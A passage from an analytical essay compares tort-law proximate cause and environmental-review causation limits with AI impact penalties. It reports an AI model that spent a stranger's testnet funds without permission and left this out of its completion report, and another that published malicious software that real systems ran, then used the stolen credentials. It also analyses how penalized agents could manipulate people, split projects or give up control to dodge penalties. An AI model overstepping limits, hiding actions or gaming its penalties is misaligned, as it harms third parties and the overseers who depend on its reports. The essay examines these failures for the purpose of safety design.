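A root-level rule in the Spec requires models to treat side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. According to Infobae, OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

An incident from June 2026 shows how a harm-based limit can conflict with a permission-based one. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model assigned to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype. The model needed test currency, which has no real-world value, but had no funded wallet. It generated accounts from recovery phrases that developers commonly use, checked 362 addresses and spent the funds in one of them. Its reasoning log shows that it considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was "acceptable"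 because the phrase was public and the currency was worthless. It then reported that the task was finished but did not mention the wallet.

Section 29's first step gives different results here depending on why spending from a stranger's wallet is wrong. If it is wrong because the owner loses money, the model created almost no risk of the relevant kind. If it is wrong because the wallet belongs to somebody else, the spending itself is the harm. Tort law sometimes takes the second view. Wright notes that it treats some intentional intrusions on people's control of their property as injuries even when they cause no further damage. OpenAI also took the second view, criticizing the model in its report for substituting "its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission".

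## Limits at the acts of other people

When a client cancels a contract after reading an agent's careless reply, the choice is hers, and a designer could stop counting consequences there. Lawyers call a later act or event that ends an earlier person's liability a superseding cause, and the usual candidate is another person's free act. This cutoff would leave the client responsible for her own decision. It would also remove a bad incentive, because a system penalized for everything people do in response to it has a reason to stop them from doing anything.

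### When a later act ends liability

In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009), the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky use a railroad crossing to compare an older approach with the Third Restatement's. A train engineer neglects to sound the horn, which would have prevented an accident. In one version, an inattentive driver goes onto the tracks and the train kills him. In another, the driver has stopped, but another driver carelessly bumps his car into the train's path. According to the Restatement's drafters, earlier judges looked for the "final" cause of an injury, so they would have excused the engineer in both cases because someone else was careless after him.

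Section 34 of the Restatement rejects that approach. When another person's act or a natural force contributes to a harm, the engineer remains liable if the harm results from the risks that made his silence careless. His silence was careless because a train might hit a car at the crossing, so he may be liable in both versions. The jury then divides the damages among everyone at fault.

The drafters call section 34 "functionally the same" as section 29, the harm-within-the-risk test, so a later act has no special power to end liability. Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this with a manufacturer that carelessly sells a car that can stall without warning. The car stalls on railroad tracks. Suppose a train's engineer has plenty of time to stop but is in a vicious mood and deliberately hits the car, or suppose instead that a sinkhole swallows it. Under section 34, the manufacturer escapes liability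 in both cases for the same reason. Both events were unexpected, and neither murder nor sinkholes were among the risks that made it careless to sell the car.

A person stays liable for harm caused by someone else's later act when the risk of that act is what made their own act dangerous. A man who hands his car keys to someone he knows is very drunk cannot avoid liability by blaming the drunk driver, since the likely crash was the reason not to hand over the keys. The gasoline seller in *Al-Hourani* was not liable because the court thought the rules about containers had nothing to do with preventing arson.

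A wrongdoer's liability also does not end because a rescuer chose to step into danger. In *Wagner v. International Railway* (1921), Cardozo wrote that "danger invites rescue" and that a wrongdoer is accountable to the rescuer even if he did not foresee one. In *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court applied the idea to a rescuer attacked by a criminal. In 2014, a drunk passenger in Denver began punching his taxi driver in an argument over the fare. Jose Garcia heard the driver cry for help and told the passenger to stop. The passenger beat Garcia, took the cab and ran him over with it.

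Garcia sued the taxi company for failing to install a partition and cameras. The jury set his damages at $1,605,000 and assigned 45% of the fault to the company and 55% to the attacker. An intermediate court divided the seven-minute incident into separate crimes. It held the company liable for the beating but treated the theft of the cab and its use as a weapon as superseding causes. The Supreme Court reinstated the jury's verdict, explaining that even an intentional crime does not end liability if it was reasonably foreseeable, and that the lower court should have left that question to the jury. By contrast, a person who carelessly starts a house fire is generally not liable for the injury if lightning strikes a rescuer trying to put it out.

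The two courts described the same seven minutes at different levels of detail, as the judges in *Hughes* did with the paraffin lamp. It is easy to foresee an attack on somebody who interrupts an assault, but harder to foresee that the attacker will use a stolen taxi.

Doctors' mistakes usually don't end liability either. If a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg and a surgeon sets it badly, the driver is generally liable for the extra harm, because injuring people exposes them to the ordinary risks of treatment. The driver generally would not be liable for the extra harm if the surgeon maimed the patient deliberately.

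Goldberg and Zipursky think section 34 misdescribes American law. When an owner leaves the keys in his car and a thief injures somebody with it, about twice as many states reject the victim's claim against the owner as usually allow it, as the Restatement's drafters acknowledge. Courts have also rejected claims against phone makers over distracted drivers, gun makers over shootings and banks over loans to bad drivers. The later acts in all these cases were foreseeable. Goldberg and Zipursky worry that under the Restatement, a manufacturer that carelessly failed to make its fertilizer harder to misuse could owe damages to everyone hurt by a terrorist's bomb made with it.

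Goldberg and Zipursky find a narrower principle in the cases about lending dangerous things. Someone who lends a car to an incompetent driver may be liable, but in most states someone who sells him one is not, because the lender keeps the right to decide who drives it. The loan and the sale could create the same risk, so if this reading is right, courts give other people's free acts some weight apart from the risk.

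### Five ways to start a forest fire

In 2018, Alexander Turner, who later led the work on attainable utility preservation, tried to write a penalty that respects other people's choices. He listed ways in which an AI system could be behind a small forest fire in California:

- It lights the fire in plain view.
- It deliberately persuades someone to light one.
- It incites someone without meaning to, though perhaps predictably.
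- It starts a fairly complicated chain of events that convinces someone to light one.
- It causes a butterfly effect that ends in a fire.

Turner doubted that these cases differ in responsibility if one takes the idea literally, since in each the fire happens if and only if the system acts. He suggested that people think of some effects as out of their hands because they are uncertain about those effects, and that a system with complete knowledge would be solely responsible.

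The simplest penalty uses an inaction baseline, which Turner called the naive counterfactual. It counts all five fires and whatever people freely choose to do because the system acted. This leads to clinginess, in which the system stops other people from causing changes.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering paint to an office. A worker then decides to paint her wall, which adds 5 units of change. The robot could prevent this by locking the paint away after delivering it, which adds 1 unit. In a second task, the robot earns 10 points for clearing a view that a neighbor's tree blocks. Felling the tree adds 15 units. The robot could instead trick the neighbor into felling it by sending a false letter about tree disease, and the letter itself adds 1 unit. The table gives the scores at λ = 1.

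| Task | Plan | Other people's acts counted | Other people's acts exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | Deliver it | 5 | 10 |
| Paint | Deliver it, then lock it away | 9 | 9 |
| View | Fell the tree | −5 | −5 |
| View | Trick the neighbor into felling it | −6 | 9 |
| Either | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty counts what other people do, the robot leaves the tree alone but also locks the paint away to stop the worker from painting her wall. Exempting other people's actions lets her paint, but the robot then tricks the neighbor into causing the change to the tree. This is scapegoating, in which a system escapes a penalty by getting someone else to cause the change.

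Counting other people's acts does not always make a system clingy. One reply to Turner was that freezing people in place is itself a large effect, so the penalty might teach the system to avoid undue influence. In the table, the robot scores higher by locking up the paint because doing so adds only 1 unit. If it added 6, locking up the paint would score only 4, and the robot would leave the worker alone. The penalty would therefore discourage drastic interference but still reward minor interference, such as locking a cupboard or not forwarding an email.

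The naive counterfactual also depends on what people would do if the system did nothing. They would probably react, perhaps by concluding that the design had failed and building another system. The world in which the first system does nothing would then contain a different AI system doing something else.

### Turner's step-by-step counterfactual

Turner first tried holding people's reactions fixed. In the comparison world, the system does nothing, but people behave as though they had watched it carry out its plan. If a person presses a button because the system pressed one, she presses hers in both worlds, so its effect cancels out of the comparison.

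This fails when the system's act makes the person's act possible. Suppose a robot pushes a vase to where a person can reach it, and the person decides to break it. In the comparison world, the robot never moves the vase, so the person reaches for it and breaks nothing. The vase is broken only in the actual world, so the robot is penalized for it.

Turner's final version, the iterative counterfactual, evaluates a plan one step at a time. It compares a simulation in which the system stops after a given step with one in which it stops just before, and penalizes only the difference. The robot is penalized for moving the vase, because the vase moves only if the robot takes that step. By the time the person breaks the vase, the robot has already moved it in both simulations, so the breakage appears in both and adds no penalty.

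The method resembles the stepwise baseline with rollouts, so it also counts delayed effects, as long as no person's choice comes in between.

Turner added a correction that penalizes the system only for effects that also occur when it completes its plan. If a robot pushes a vase off a table and catches it on the next step, a simulation that stops after the push shows a broken vase, although the real vase survives. The system also cannot easily avoid penalties just because a disaster was coming anyway. If an asteroid is about to strike the Earth, the system avoids a penalty only for damage that the asteroid would have done to the same object, at the same time and in the same way.

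The number of simulations grows with the length of the plan but not with the number of people involved. However, the method assumes that the system predicts everyone perfectly and can tell which parts of the world are people making choices.

The next table applies the rules to the five fires. The last column shows each rule's result as if a person had done what the system did. In the last row, no one's choice comes between the system's act and the fire.

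| How the fire starts | Naive counterfactual | Iterative counterfactual | Tort law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting it | Counted | Counted | Liable |
| Deliberately persuading someone | Counted | Not counted | Liable |
| Inciting someone by accident, but predictably | Counted | Not counted | Liable if careless |
| A complicated chain that convinces someone | Counted | Not counted | Probably not liable |
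| A butterfly effect | Counted | Counted | Not liable |

The iterative counterfactual counts butterfly effects against the system but exempts deliberate persuasion, and hardly anyone would agree with either result. Tort law does the opposite, because liability depends on what a person intended or could have foreseen, while Turner's rule depends only on whether someone else's choice came in between.

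Turner concluded that if the system can manipulate people, the penalty becomes useless, because the system can make them do what it would be penalized for doing itself. It could threaten them or, if it can reach them directly, coerce them in other ways. He considered penalizing the system for eliminating people but thought such a rule would be hard to write, and it would leave other kinds of coercion available. He saw no way, without judging values, to distinguish a system that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one whose action is followed by someone deciding to break a vase. He ended up slightly more pessimistic about whether a concise solution exists.

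### Two systems that excuse each other

The other actor can also be an AI system. Stuart Armstrong first noticed that if two AI systems are each ready to take over the other's task, each has almost no impact when measured from an inaction baseline.

Suppose a task earns 20 points and causes 50 units of change. At λ = 1, a system working alone would score −30, so it would do nothing. If another system is ready to do the task in its place, doing nothing leads to the same 50 units of change, so the difference is zero and the system scores 20. Each system then accepts a job it would not do alone. A system could also arrange this by building a backup during an earlier task, when the backup is still idle and changes very little.

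The designer can respond by applying the penalty to all the tasks together, so that building the backup counts as the cause of the later damage. But a system that tries to reduce its total impact over many tasks also has a reason to influence the people who assign them, so that they ask for easier things.

Turner guessed that a better rule might resemble the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it. It averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. For the two systems, whichever joins first adds all 50 units and the other adds none, so each is penalized for 25, scores −5 and would refuse the job.

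The Shapley value has its own loophole, because a system can reduce its penalty by building more backups. If ten systems are ready and any one of them could do the whole job, each is penalized for 5 units and scores 15. The Shapley value also doesn't solve the gunpoint problem. Breaking the vase takes both the push and the blow, so the robot and the person are each penalized for half, whether or not the robot held a gun.

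### Counting only some paths

Other researchers divide an effect by the route it takes. They draw a causal graph, in which arrows lead from the system's action to the things it influences, and decide which chains of arrows, or paths, to count. In 2022, Jonathan Richens and two colleagues defined harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(outcome under the default) − U(actual outcome))

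U measures how well off the affected people are. As in relative reachability, the "max" keeps gains from canceling losses. A path-specific version counts only the harm along chosen paths. A designer could then count harm that a system does directly but not harm that passes through another person's decision.

Suppose a system that manages a building turns off the sprinklers to save money. An arsonist hears about it and sets a fire he would not otherwise have set. The table gives the loss in this situation and in the three that did not happen.

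| | No fire set | Fire set |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers on | 0 | 10 |
| Sprinklers off | 0 | 100 |

With the sprinklers on, there would have been no fire, so the total harm is 100. To isolate the direct harm, the designer can assume the arsonist does what he would have done with the sprinklers on, which is nothing. Turning them off then causes no loss, so the direct harm is 0. To isolate the harm that passes through the arsonist, the designer can assume the sprinklers stay on and he sets the fire anyway, which causes a loss of 10. The other 90 units arise only when the sprinklers are off and he sets the fire, so they belong to neither path.

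The designer could instead treat the arsonist's actual conduct as fixed. Given the fire, turning off the sprinklers raises the loss from 10 to 100, so the direct harm is 90. Both calculations measure a direct effect, but the system is responsible for none of the damage under the first and most of it under the second. The second is probably more consistent with Section 34, since sprinklers exist to limit fires, whoever starts them.

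In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt used paths for a different purpose, aiming to train systems that have no incentive to manipulate "delicate" things, such as a person's opinions. A thing is delicate if it is hard to score correctly and vulnerable to deliberate influence. The researchers' path-specific objective rewards the system only for effects that do not pass through the delicate thing.

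Suppose a news recommender earns a point for every click. Balanced articles get 10 clicks. Inflammatory articles get 9 at first, but they change the reader's tastes and so get 5 more later. An ordinary objective includes all 14 clicks, so the recommender chooses the inflammatory articles. The path-specific objective calculates clicks as though the reader's tastes had developed as they would have under a default choice of articles. The inflammatory articles then get only 9 clicks, so the recommender chooses the balanced ones.

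This removes the reward for scapegoating. The robot whose goal was to remove the tree would earn nothing if its plan worked by changing the neighbor's mind. But Farquhar and his colleagues' method does not penalize changing someone's mind by accident. If the inflammatory articles earned 11 clicks immediately, the recommender would choose them and receive no penalty for the lasting effect on the reader. The method therefore works best for things that are hard to disturb by accident.

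In both methods, the designer decides which paths count. No calculation on the graph can show that a reader's opinions are delicate and her choice of lunch is not, or that a warning is a proper way to influence someone and a false letter is not. Marking a few paths may still take less work than listing every harm. In tort law, a jury makes much the same decision after the harm, when it knows which path the harm took. A designer has to mark the paths in advance, and if the graph has no arrow for the way a system influences someone, the method cannot exclude that influence.

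### Direct and facilitated harm in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models treats whether a harm occurs through another person's act as one consideration among several. *Claude's Constitution*, in the version online in June 2026, states that direct harms are generally worse than "facilitated harms that occur via the free actions of a third party". It also holds the model to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgment than for what someone asked it to do. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the constitution is a crucial part of training and directly shapes how the models behave.

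Anthropic illustrates each distinction with a human example. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks into a house. Anthropic adds that these differences in culpability hold even if all four behaved wrongly in some sense.

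The constitution also lists factors that affect how much weight Claude should give a possible harm, including its probability, its severity, how many people it affects, whether anyone consented and whether Claude is the "proximate cause". Anthropic uses that term for causing the harm directly rather than helping a human who causes it, and notes that being a distal cause is not good either. This is the everyday sense of "nearest cause". Under the legal sense, a court could find that a man who hands his car keys to a drunk driver proximately caused the crash, but he would not be a proximate cause in Anthropic's sense.

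Another person's free act therefore reduces the weight of a harm without removing it, and a large enough harm can still be decisive. For the worst harms, Anthropic's constitution makes no such reduction. One of its hard constraints, which the model must never break, forbids giving significant help to a bioweapons attack, even though other people would have to carry it out. By contrast, Turner's iterative counterfactual would exempt the attack from any penalty if those people chose it freely.

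Another consideration on the list is the model's "counterfactual impact", for example whether the requested information is already freely available. A model adds little by repeating what anyone can find in a library. But this consideration has the same weakness as the case of the two systems that excuse each other. If several companies' models would all answer a dangerous question, each adds little beyond the others, and the person asking still gets an answer.

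Anthropic also writes that the model should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. The impact penalties in the earlier examples always score doing nothing as zero, so a system that withholds a warning receives no penalty for what follows. The constitution requires the model to weigh the downsides of refusing as well.

### The package that 15 outside systems ran

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a 2026 incident that tests these rules. In an exercise, the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computers. Its prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that provided the environment. The model published a malicious software package on a real public registry, expecting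 the fictional company's systems to install it.

The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic says the model did not know the company existed when it published the package.

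If a person had done this, the 15 installations would almost certainly not be superseding causes, because the risk that strangers will run malicious software is what makes publishing it wrong. It would not matter that the publisher had never heard of the victims, since judges ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not who would suffer it.

The result under Turner's iterative counterfactual is less certain, because it depends on whether the installations count as other people's choices. The scanner installed the package automatically, which makes the installation look less like a person's choice. But people at the company had decided to build a scanner that installs unknown packages. If the installation counts as their act, the model receives no penalty for it. The model would still be penalized for using the stolen credentials, since it took that step itself.

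Under the constitution, the harm looks direct. The people who ran the package did not decide to hurt anyone, so the model is more like the locksmith who breaks in than the one who teaches a class. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) says the upload arguably violated one of the hard constraints. It also reports that Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, would not claim that Claude follows the constitution every time.

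The model's mistake about where it was matters more here than the choice of cutoff. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the certificates that secured its connections and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. When automated scanners began to install the package, it took them for part of the exercise. A penalty based on the model's own predictions would therefore have counted almost no harm to real people, with or without a cutoff at other people's acts. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this mistake more directly, because it says that models should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. Anthropic takes a similar view, writing that the lengths to which the model went fell short of ideal behavior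 whatever it believed about its environment.

Superseding causes also matter for the people who set up the exercise. If a court found it careless to give a system trained to break into computers an open internet connection, the model's decision to attack real computers would hardly excuse them, because such attacks are what makes the connection dangerous. The law does not treat an AI system as a person whom a victim can sue, so if the model's choice ended the liability of everyone who acted before it, the owners of the 15 systems would have nobody to hold responsible.

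## How environmental review limits the effects it must consider

Officials who review a project's environmental effects have to set a cutoff before anybody acts, as the designer of an impact penalty does. Tort judges set theirs after somebody has been hurt. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, an American federal agency that plans to build, fund or approve a major project must first write an environmental impact statement, even if nobody has been injured or done anything wrong. The statement describes the project's significant effects and compares feasible alternatives.

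NEPA requires an agency only to report a project's predicted effects, so the agency may still approve the project if it values the benefits more. A side-effect penalty automatically lowers a plan's score for its predicted effects. A cutoff on which effects count therefore limits what officials must find out under NEPA, but in a penalty it limits what the AI system has a reason to avoid.

### Fear near Three Mile Island

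The U.S. Supreme Court brought proximate cause into environmental review in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was idle for refueling. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered letting the idle reactor restart, an association of local residents said the commission must first study the psychological harm that a restart would cause them. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers effects on health, including psychological health.

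Justice Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected this argument because NEPA covers an effect only if it has "a reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. He compared this requirement to proximate cause. Restarting the reactor would create a risk of an accident, residents would perceive the risk, and the perception would make some of them ill. Rehnquist held that this chain was too long because a risk is not itself an event in the physical world. NEPA did cover the physical effects of an actual accident, but the Commission had already studied those.

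He also had practical concerns. Agencies would need psychiatric expertise that they had no other use for, and they would struggle to separate people made ill by fear from people upset by a policy they disliked. In his view, the severity of a harm did not determine whether NEPA covered it. If strict new federal standards forced good hospitals to close and many patients died, NEPA would not cover the deaths, because they would not result from a change in the physical environment.

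Excluding fear would be useful in an impact penalty too, because a system that lost points whenever people worried about its plans would have a reason to hide them.

Rehnquist added in a footnote that a causal link too weak for tort damages might still be strong enough for an impact statement, and the reverse. In both fields, he wrote, judges must look to the policies behind the law to draw "a manageable line". On this view, a designer of side-effect penalties cannot simply copy tort law's limit.

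### The trucks an agency could not refuse

From 1982, a moratorium kept Mexican trucking companies from getting new permits to operate inside the United States. In 2001 the President announced that he would lift it once new safety rules were ready. Congress then barred the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration from processing the companies' applications until it issued such rules. The agency studied the pollution that roadside inspections under the rules would cause, but not the pollution from the trucks themselves. An appeals court held that it should also have studied the trucks' pollution, because their arrival was reasonably foreseeable.

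In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), Justice Thomas wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that the agency did not have to study the trucks' environmental effects. By law, it had to register any company that met the safety and financial requirements, so once the President lifted the moratorium, it could not turn trucks away for polluting. Thomas wrote that an agency without the legal authority to prevent an effect "cannot be considered a legally relevant 'cause' of the effect".

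He also relied on the purposes of an impact statement, which are to inform the agency's decision and let the public comment on it. A study of the trucks would have served neither purpose, because the agency could not have acted on the results.

The trucks' pollution passed, or at least came close to passing, the "but for" test. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Decision to Let Mexican Trucks Roll* criticizes the ruling because the causal connection between the rules and the trucks' pollution was close. The Court reached the same result under federal air-quality regulations. Those regulations define causation by the "but for" test, but they count later emissions only if the agency can practicably control them.

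The dispute was partly about the baseline. Suppose the trucks would emit 1,000 tons of pollution a year and the inspections 5 tons. Without the rules the trucks would have stayed out, so measured against that baseline the rules add 1,005 tons. The agency instead assumed that the President's decision would bring the trucks in, so it would count only the 5 tons from inspections. The trucks could not legally have entered without the rules, since Congress had made them wait until the rules were in place. The Court accepted the agency's assumption anyway, because the decision to admit the trucks belonged to the President.

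### The Uinta Basin Railway

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) concerned a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah that would connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national rail network, and so to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, prepared an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendixes. The statement covered the effects of building and running the line, such as damage to wetlands, but did not fully analyze the extra drilling in the basin or the extra refining on the coast.

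The Board estimated that the added oil production could account for 0.04% to 0.1% of global greenhouse-gas emissions. The higher figure is about Sweden's share. The Board approved the railway in December 2021, but an appeals court canceled the approval, ruling that the drilling and refining were reasonably foreseeable effects that the Board should have examined more closely.

On May 29, 2025, all eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that the appeals court should have deferred to the Board. He wrote that agencies preparing impact statements make "fact-dependent, context-specific, and policy-laden choices" about how far their review should extend, and that judges should accept any choice within a broad range of reasonable ones.

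Kavanaugh also held that the appeals court had misread NEPA. The law concerns the effects of the "proposed action", which here meant the railway. New oil wells and busier refineries would be separate projects, and a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation". This applied even though the wells were foreseeable and some might never exist without the railway. Kavanaugh added that the Board had no authority over drilling or refining, so *Public Citizen* led to the same result.

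This limit does not depend on how distant or delayed an effect is. Kavanaugh wrote that NEPA can cover run-off that harms fish many miles downstream and emissions that predictably pollute other areas, because these effects come from the project itself. The Board might therefore have to study harm to fish a hundred miles from the track but not the effects of an oil well beside it.

He conceded that it may be unclear where one project ends, as when a developer builds houses next to a ski resort while the resort is being built. In such cases too, judges should accept a reasonable line that the agency draws.

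One reason he gave was that lawsuits under NEPA had delayed or stopped many projects, including wind and solar farms, and made agencies write ever longer reports. In 2023 Congress had set a limit of 150 pages and two years for an impact statement.

### The concurrence and the critics

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the majority had rested its analysis unnecessarily on policy. She would first ask which considerations the agency's own statute allows it to act on. If the statute rules out a consideration, the agency may leave it out of the review. Otherwise, if the agency left out an effect as too remote, judges should ask whether that choice was arbitrary.

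The answer to the first question settled this case. American railways must carry any cargo on reasonable request, so in Sotomayor's view the Board could not reject or restrict the line because of what other people would do with the oil. But one Board member had thought it could refuse approval on that ground, particularly because the railway's "entire purpose" was to increase oil production.

The two opinions would probably lead to different results if an agency had the power to refuse a railway because of the oil. Under Sotomayor's approach, more authority to prevent a harm brings a greater duty to study it, so the agency would need a good reason to leave the wells out of its review. Kavanaugh's approach would still let the agency leave them out as separate projects.

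Critics object that the majority used tort law's terms but not its rules, under which another person's foreseeable act usually does not end liability. *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, gives the example of someone who unlatches a gate and lets a bull into a crowded fairground. That person would be responsible for the injuries, even though opening a gate is a minor act.

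The critics also think environmental review needs a looser limit than tort law. Before the ruling, Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court (Part III)* (2024) argued that the policies behind proximate cause do not apply to NEPA. Judges limit damages partly to keep them proportionate to the wrong, but an agency that studies an extra effect pays no damages. This is a strong reply to the analogy with tort, though it does not address Kavanaugh's complaint about delay.

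Another objection is that the ski resort example conflicts with Kavanaugh's suggestion that the houses and resort might form a single project within the federal agency's authority. In the 1989 case he cited, the houses were to stand on private land under state and local regulation, outside that authority. Without some exception for parts of a single project, though, an agency could divide a highway into short stretches and review each one as if the others did not exist, a practice environmental lawyers call segmentation.

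The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* (2025) points to an inconsistency between environmental review and the rules on who may sue in federal court. People may sue only if their injury is "fairly traceable" to what they complain about. The owners of the oil rights would almost certainly have met that test if the government had canceled the railway, even though the same link between the railway and the oil is too weak to require discussion in an impact statement.

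Legal Planet's *The Seven County Case and the Limits of Causation Under NEPA* proposes other limits, based on whether an effect is foreseeable, whether anyone can analyze it, and how much it matters to the environment. The last limit depends on a judgment about what matters.

The ruling does not require agencies to study the effects of other projects, but the American College of Environmental Lawyers notes that they still may. The case continued because the Supreme Court had not considered the appeals court's findings that the Board had violated two other statutes. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the appeals court sent the matter back to the Board in October 2025 without canceling the railway's approval.

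### Oil from Horse Hill

Eleven months before *Seven County*, the UK Supreme Court required an assessment of emissions that arise far from the project under review. In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), Sarah Finch challenged the council's permission for oil extraction at Horse Hill in southern England. The council's environmental assessment had left out the greenhouse gases that burning the oil would release.

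Maxwell (2024) reports that the justices split three to two. Lord Leggatt wrote for the majority, joined by Lord Kitchin and Lady Rose, while Lords Sales and Richards dissented. The majority held that the assessment was unlawful because it left out the emissions from burning the oil once refined into fuel (summarized in Landmark Chambers' *Downstream from Finch*). The council therefore had to decide the application again.

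According to Solicitors Journal's *Making sense of the decision in Finch*, Leggatt treated what counts as a project's effect as a question of causation. He added that nobody can answer it without knowing the purpose of asking. He identified the purposes as basing decisions on full information and letting the public take part in them.

Thomas had identified nearly the same purposes in *Public Citizen*, and Rehnquist had also told judges to look to the policies behind the law. Yet the British council had to count emissions that arise only after other people refine, sell and burn the oil, while the American board could leave out the refineries.

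The two cases are hard to compare directly because the courts applied different statutes and Kavanaugh gave great weight to the agency's own judgment. The council was also approving oil extraction, while the Board was approving only a railway that would carry oil. If the council could refuse permission because of the emissions, Sotomayor's first step would not have excused it from studying them either.

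The disagreement is still evidence against a neutral line, meaning one that follows from the causal facts alone. Nobody in *Seven County* needed to dispute that the railway would lead to more drilling, and the Board had estimated the emissions. A causal graph of the project would run from the track to the wells, then to the refineries and car exhausts, but it would not show that the wells are a "separate project". Kavanaugh did not claim otherwise, since he called such choices policy-laden and left them largely to the agency.

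### Three rules for an AI agent

The American cases contain three criteria that a designer could turn into rules for an AI agent:

- Count only the effects of the agent's own project.
- Count only effects that the agent has the power to prevent.
- Count only effects that could change the agent's decision.

Suppose a company tells an agent to build an automatic feed that sends customer records to a marketing firm. The agent may not refuse, but it can choose how to build the feed. The table shows how each rule applies to some possible effects.

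| Effect | Own project | Power to prevent | Could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless design leaves addresses on a public server, where strangers find them months later | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| One design includes phone numbers, and the firm's callers harass customers | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| The firm sends junk mail, whichever design the agent uses | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
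| The company's website slows down equally under every design | Counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| One design sends an employee a few needless notices | Counted | Counted | Not counted |

The own-project rule exempts the harassment, although the agent could have prevented it by leaving out the phone numbers. It would do so even if the company wanted the feed only for the phone campaign. Unlike an exemption for other people's acts, the rule would also exempt what the agent itself does under a different project, but it would still count the mistakes of a contractor who helps build the feed.

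The rule also encourages segmentation, in which an agent splits up a project to avoid a penalty. Suppose building the feed and running the phone campaign together earn 20 points and cause 30 units of harm, all of it from the campaign. At λ = 1, doing both would score −10, so the agent does nothing. If it can register the campaign as a separate project and hand it to another agent, building the feed incurs no penalty. A designer can prevent this by fixing the project's boundaries in advance, but then has to decide which later activities belong to it. Kavanaugh's concern about delays from environmental review gives designers little reason to accept these gaps, because a system that can already predict the campaign does not need years to study it.

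The power-to-prevent rule depends on what "power" means. If it means ability, the rule is no narrower than the "but for" test, because a system that can always do nothing can prevent every change it factually causes. The truck agency did not have to consider the trucks' effects because it had no legal right to do nothing.

If an agent has "power" to prevent a harm only when it is permitted to, anyone who can forbid it to refuse can remove that harm from its penalty. Two agents can also contribute to a harm that neither is penalized for. One might build feeds without being allowed to question how the firm uses them, while another makes calls without being allowed to question where the numbers came from, and neither would count the harassment. Sotomayor noted that other public bodies had authority over drilling and refining, but a group of AI agents may include none with authority over the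 harm.

This version does give the agent less reason to seek control over other people, because gaining authority brings more effects into its penalty. But it may also lead the agent to give up control that people would like it to keep. An agent could schedule 10,000 marketing messages and then delete the account that can cancel them. The penalty would count none of the messages if it depends on the agent's power when they go out, but all of them if it depends on the agent's power when it schedules them.

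The third rule, based on usefulness to the decision, fits a penalty best. It follows the economic argument about liability, in which a harm matters only when some options make it more likely than others. The rule could also help with the solvent that the system has not studied, because it gives the system a reason to study the solvent before using it if the findings could reverse its choice.

The rule can still allow many small harms. Suppose a reckless plan earns 10 points and a careful one 9, and the reckless plan causes four extra harms of 0.4 each. The reckless plan still wins with 9.6 if only one harm is counted, but all four lower its score to 8.4, so the careful plan should win. The regulations in force at the time of *Public Citizen* addressed a similar problem by requiring agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable actions.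 A designer would also have to test the harms as a group.

The harder problem is that the usefulness of information depends on what the decision-maker takes into account. An agency's statute lists what the agency may consider, so Sotomayor could conclude that a study of the oil would not help the Board. In a penalty, the designer's distance measure and λ determine what counts. If the measure gives no weight to poisoned wells, nothing the system could learn about a well would change a plan's score, so under this rule the system has no reason to investigate.

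## Whether legal cutoffs describe causation or express moral judgment

Justice Kavanaugh described an agency's decision about how far to trace a project's effects as policy-laden. Many tort judges have instead described their own limits as facts about where one cause stops and another takes over. On that view, an investigator could find a cutoff by studying what happened, just as she could find out how a fire started. Andrews thought a cutoff depends on somebody's view of who ought to pay. Legal scholars usually call the first view formalist and the second legal realist.

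### The air rifle

In 1920, Harvard law professor Joseph Beale proposed a test that resembles physics. A person's act sets a force in motion, and a court follows that force until it "has come to rest in a position of apparent safety". If a new force later combines with it to cause harm, the harm is too remote. The test seems to need only observation, since a witness can report whether a cart was still rolling or a fuse was still burning.

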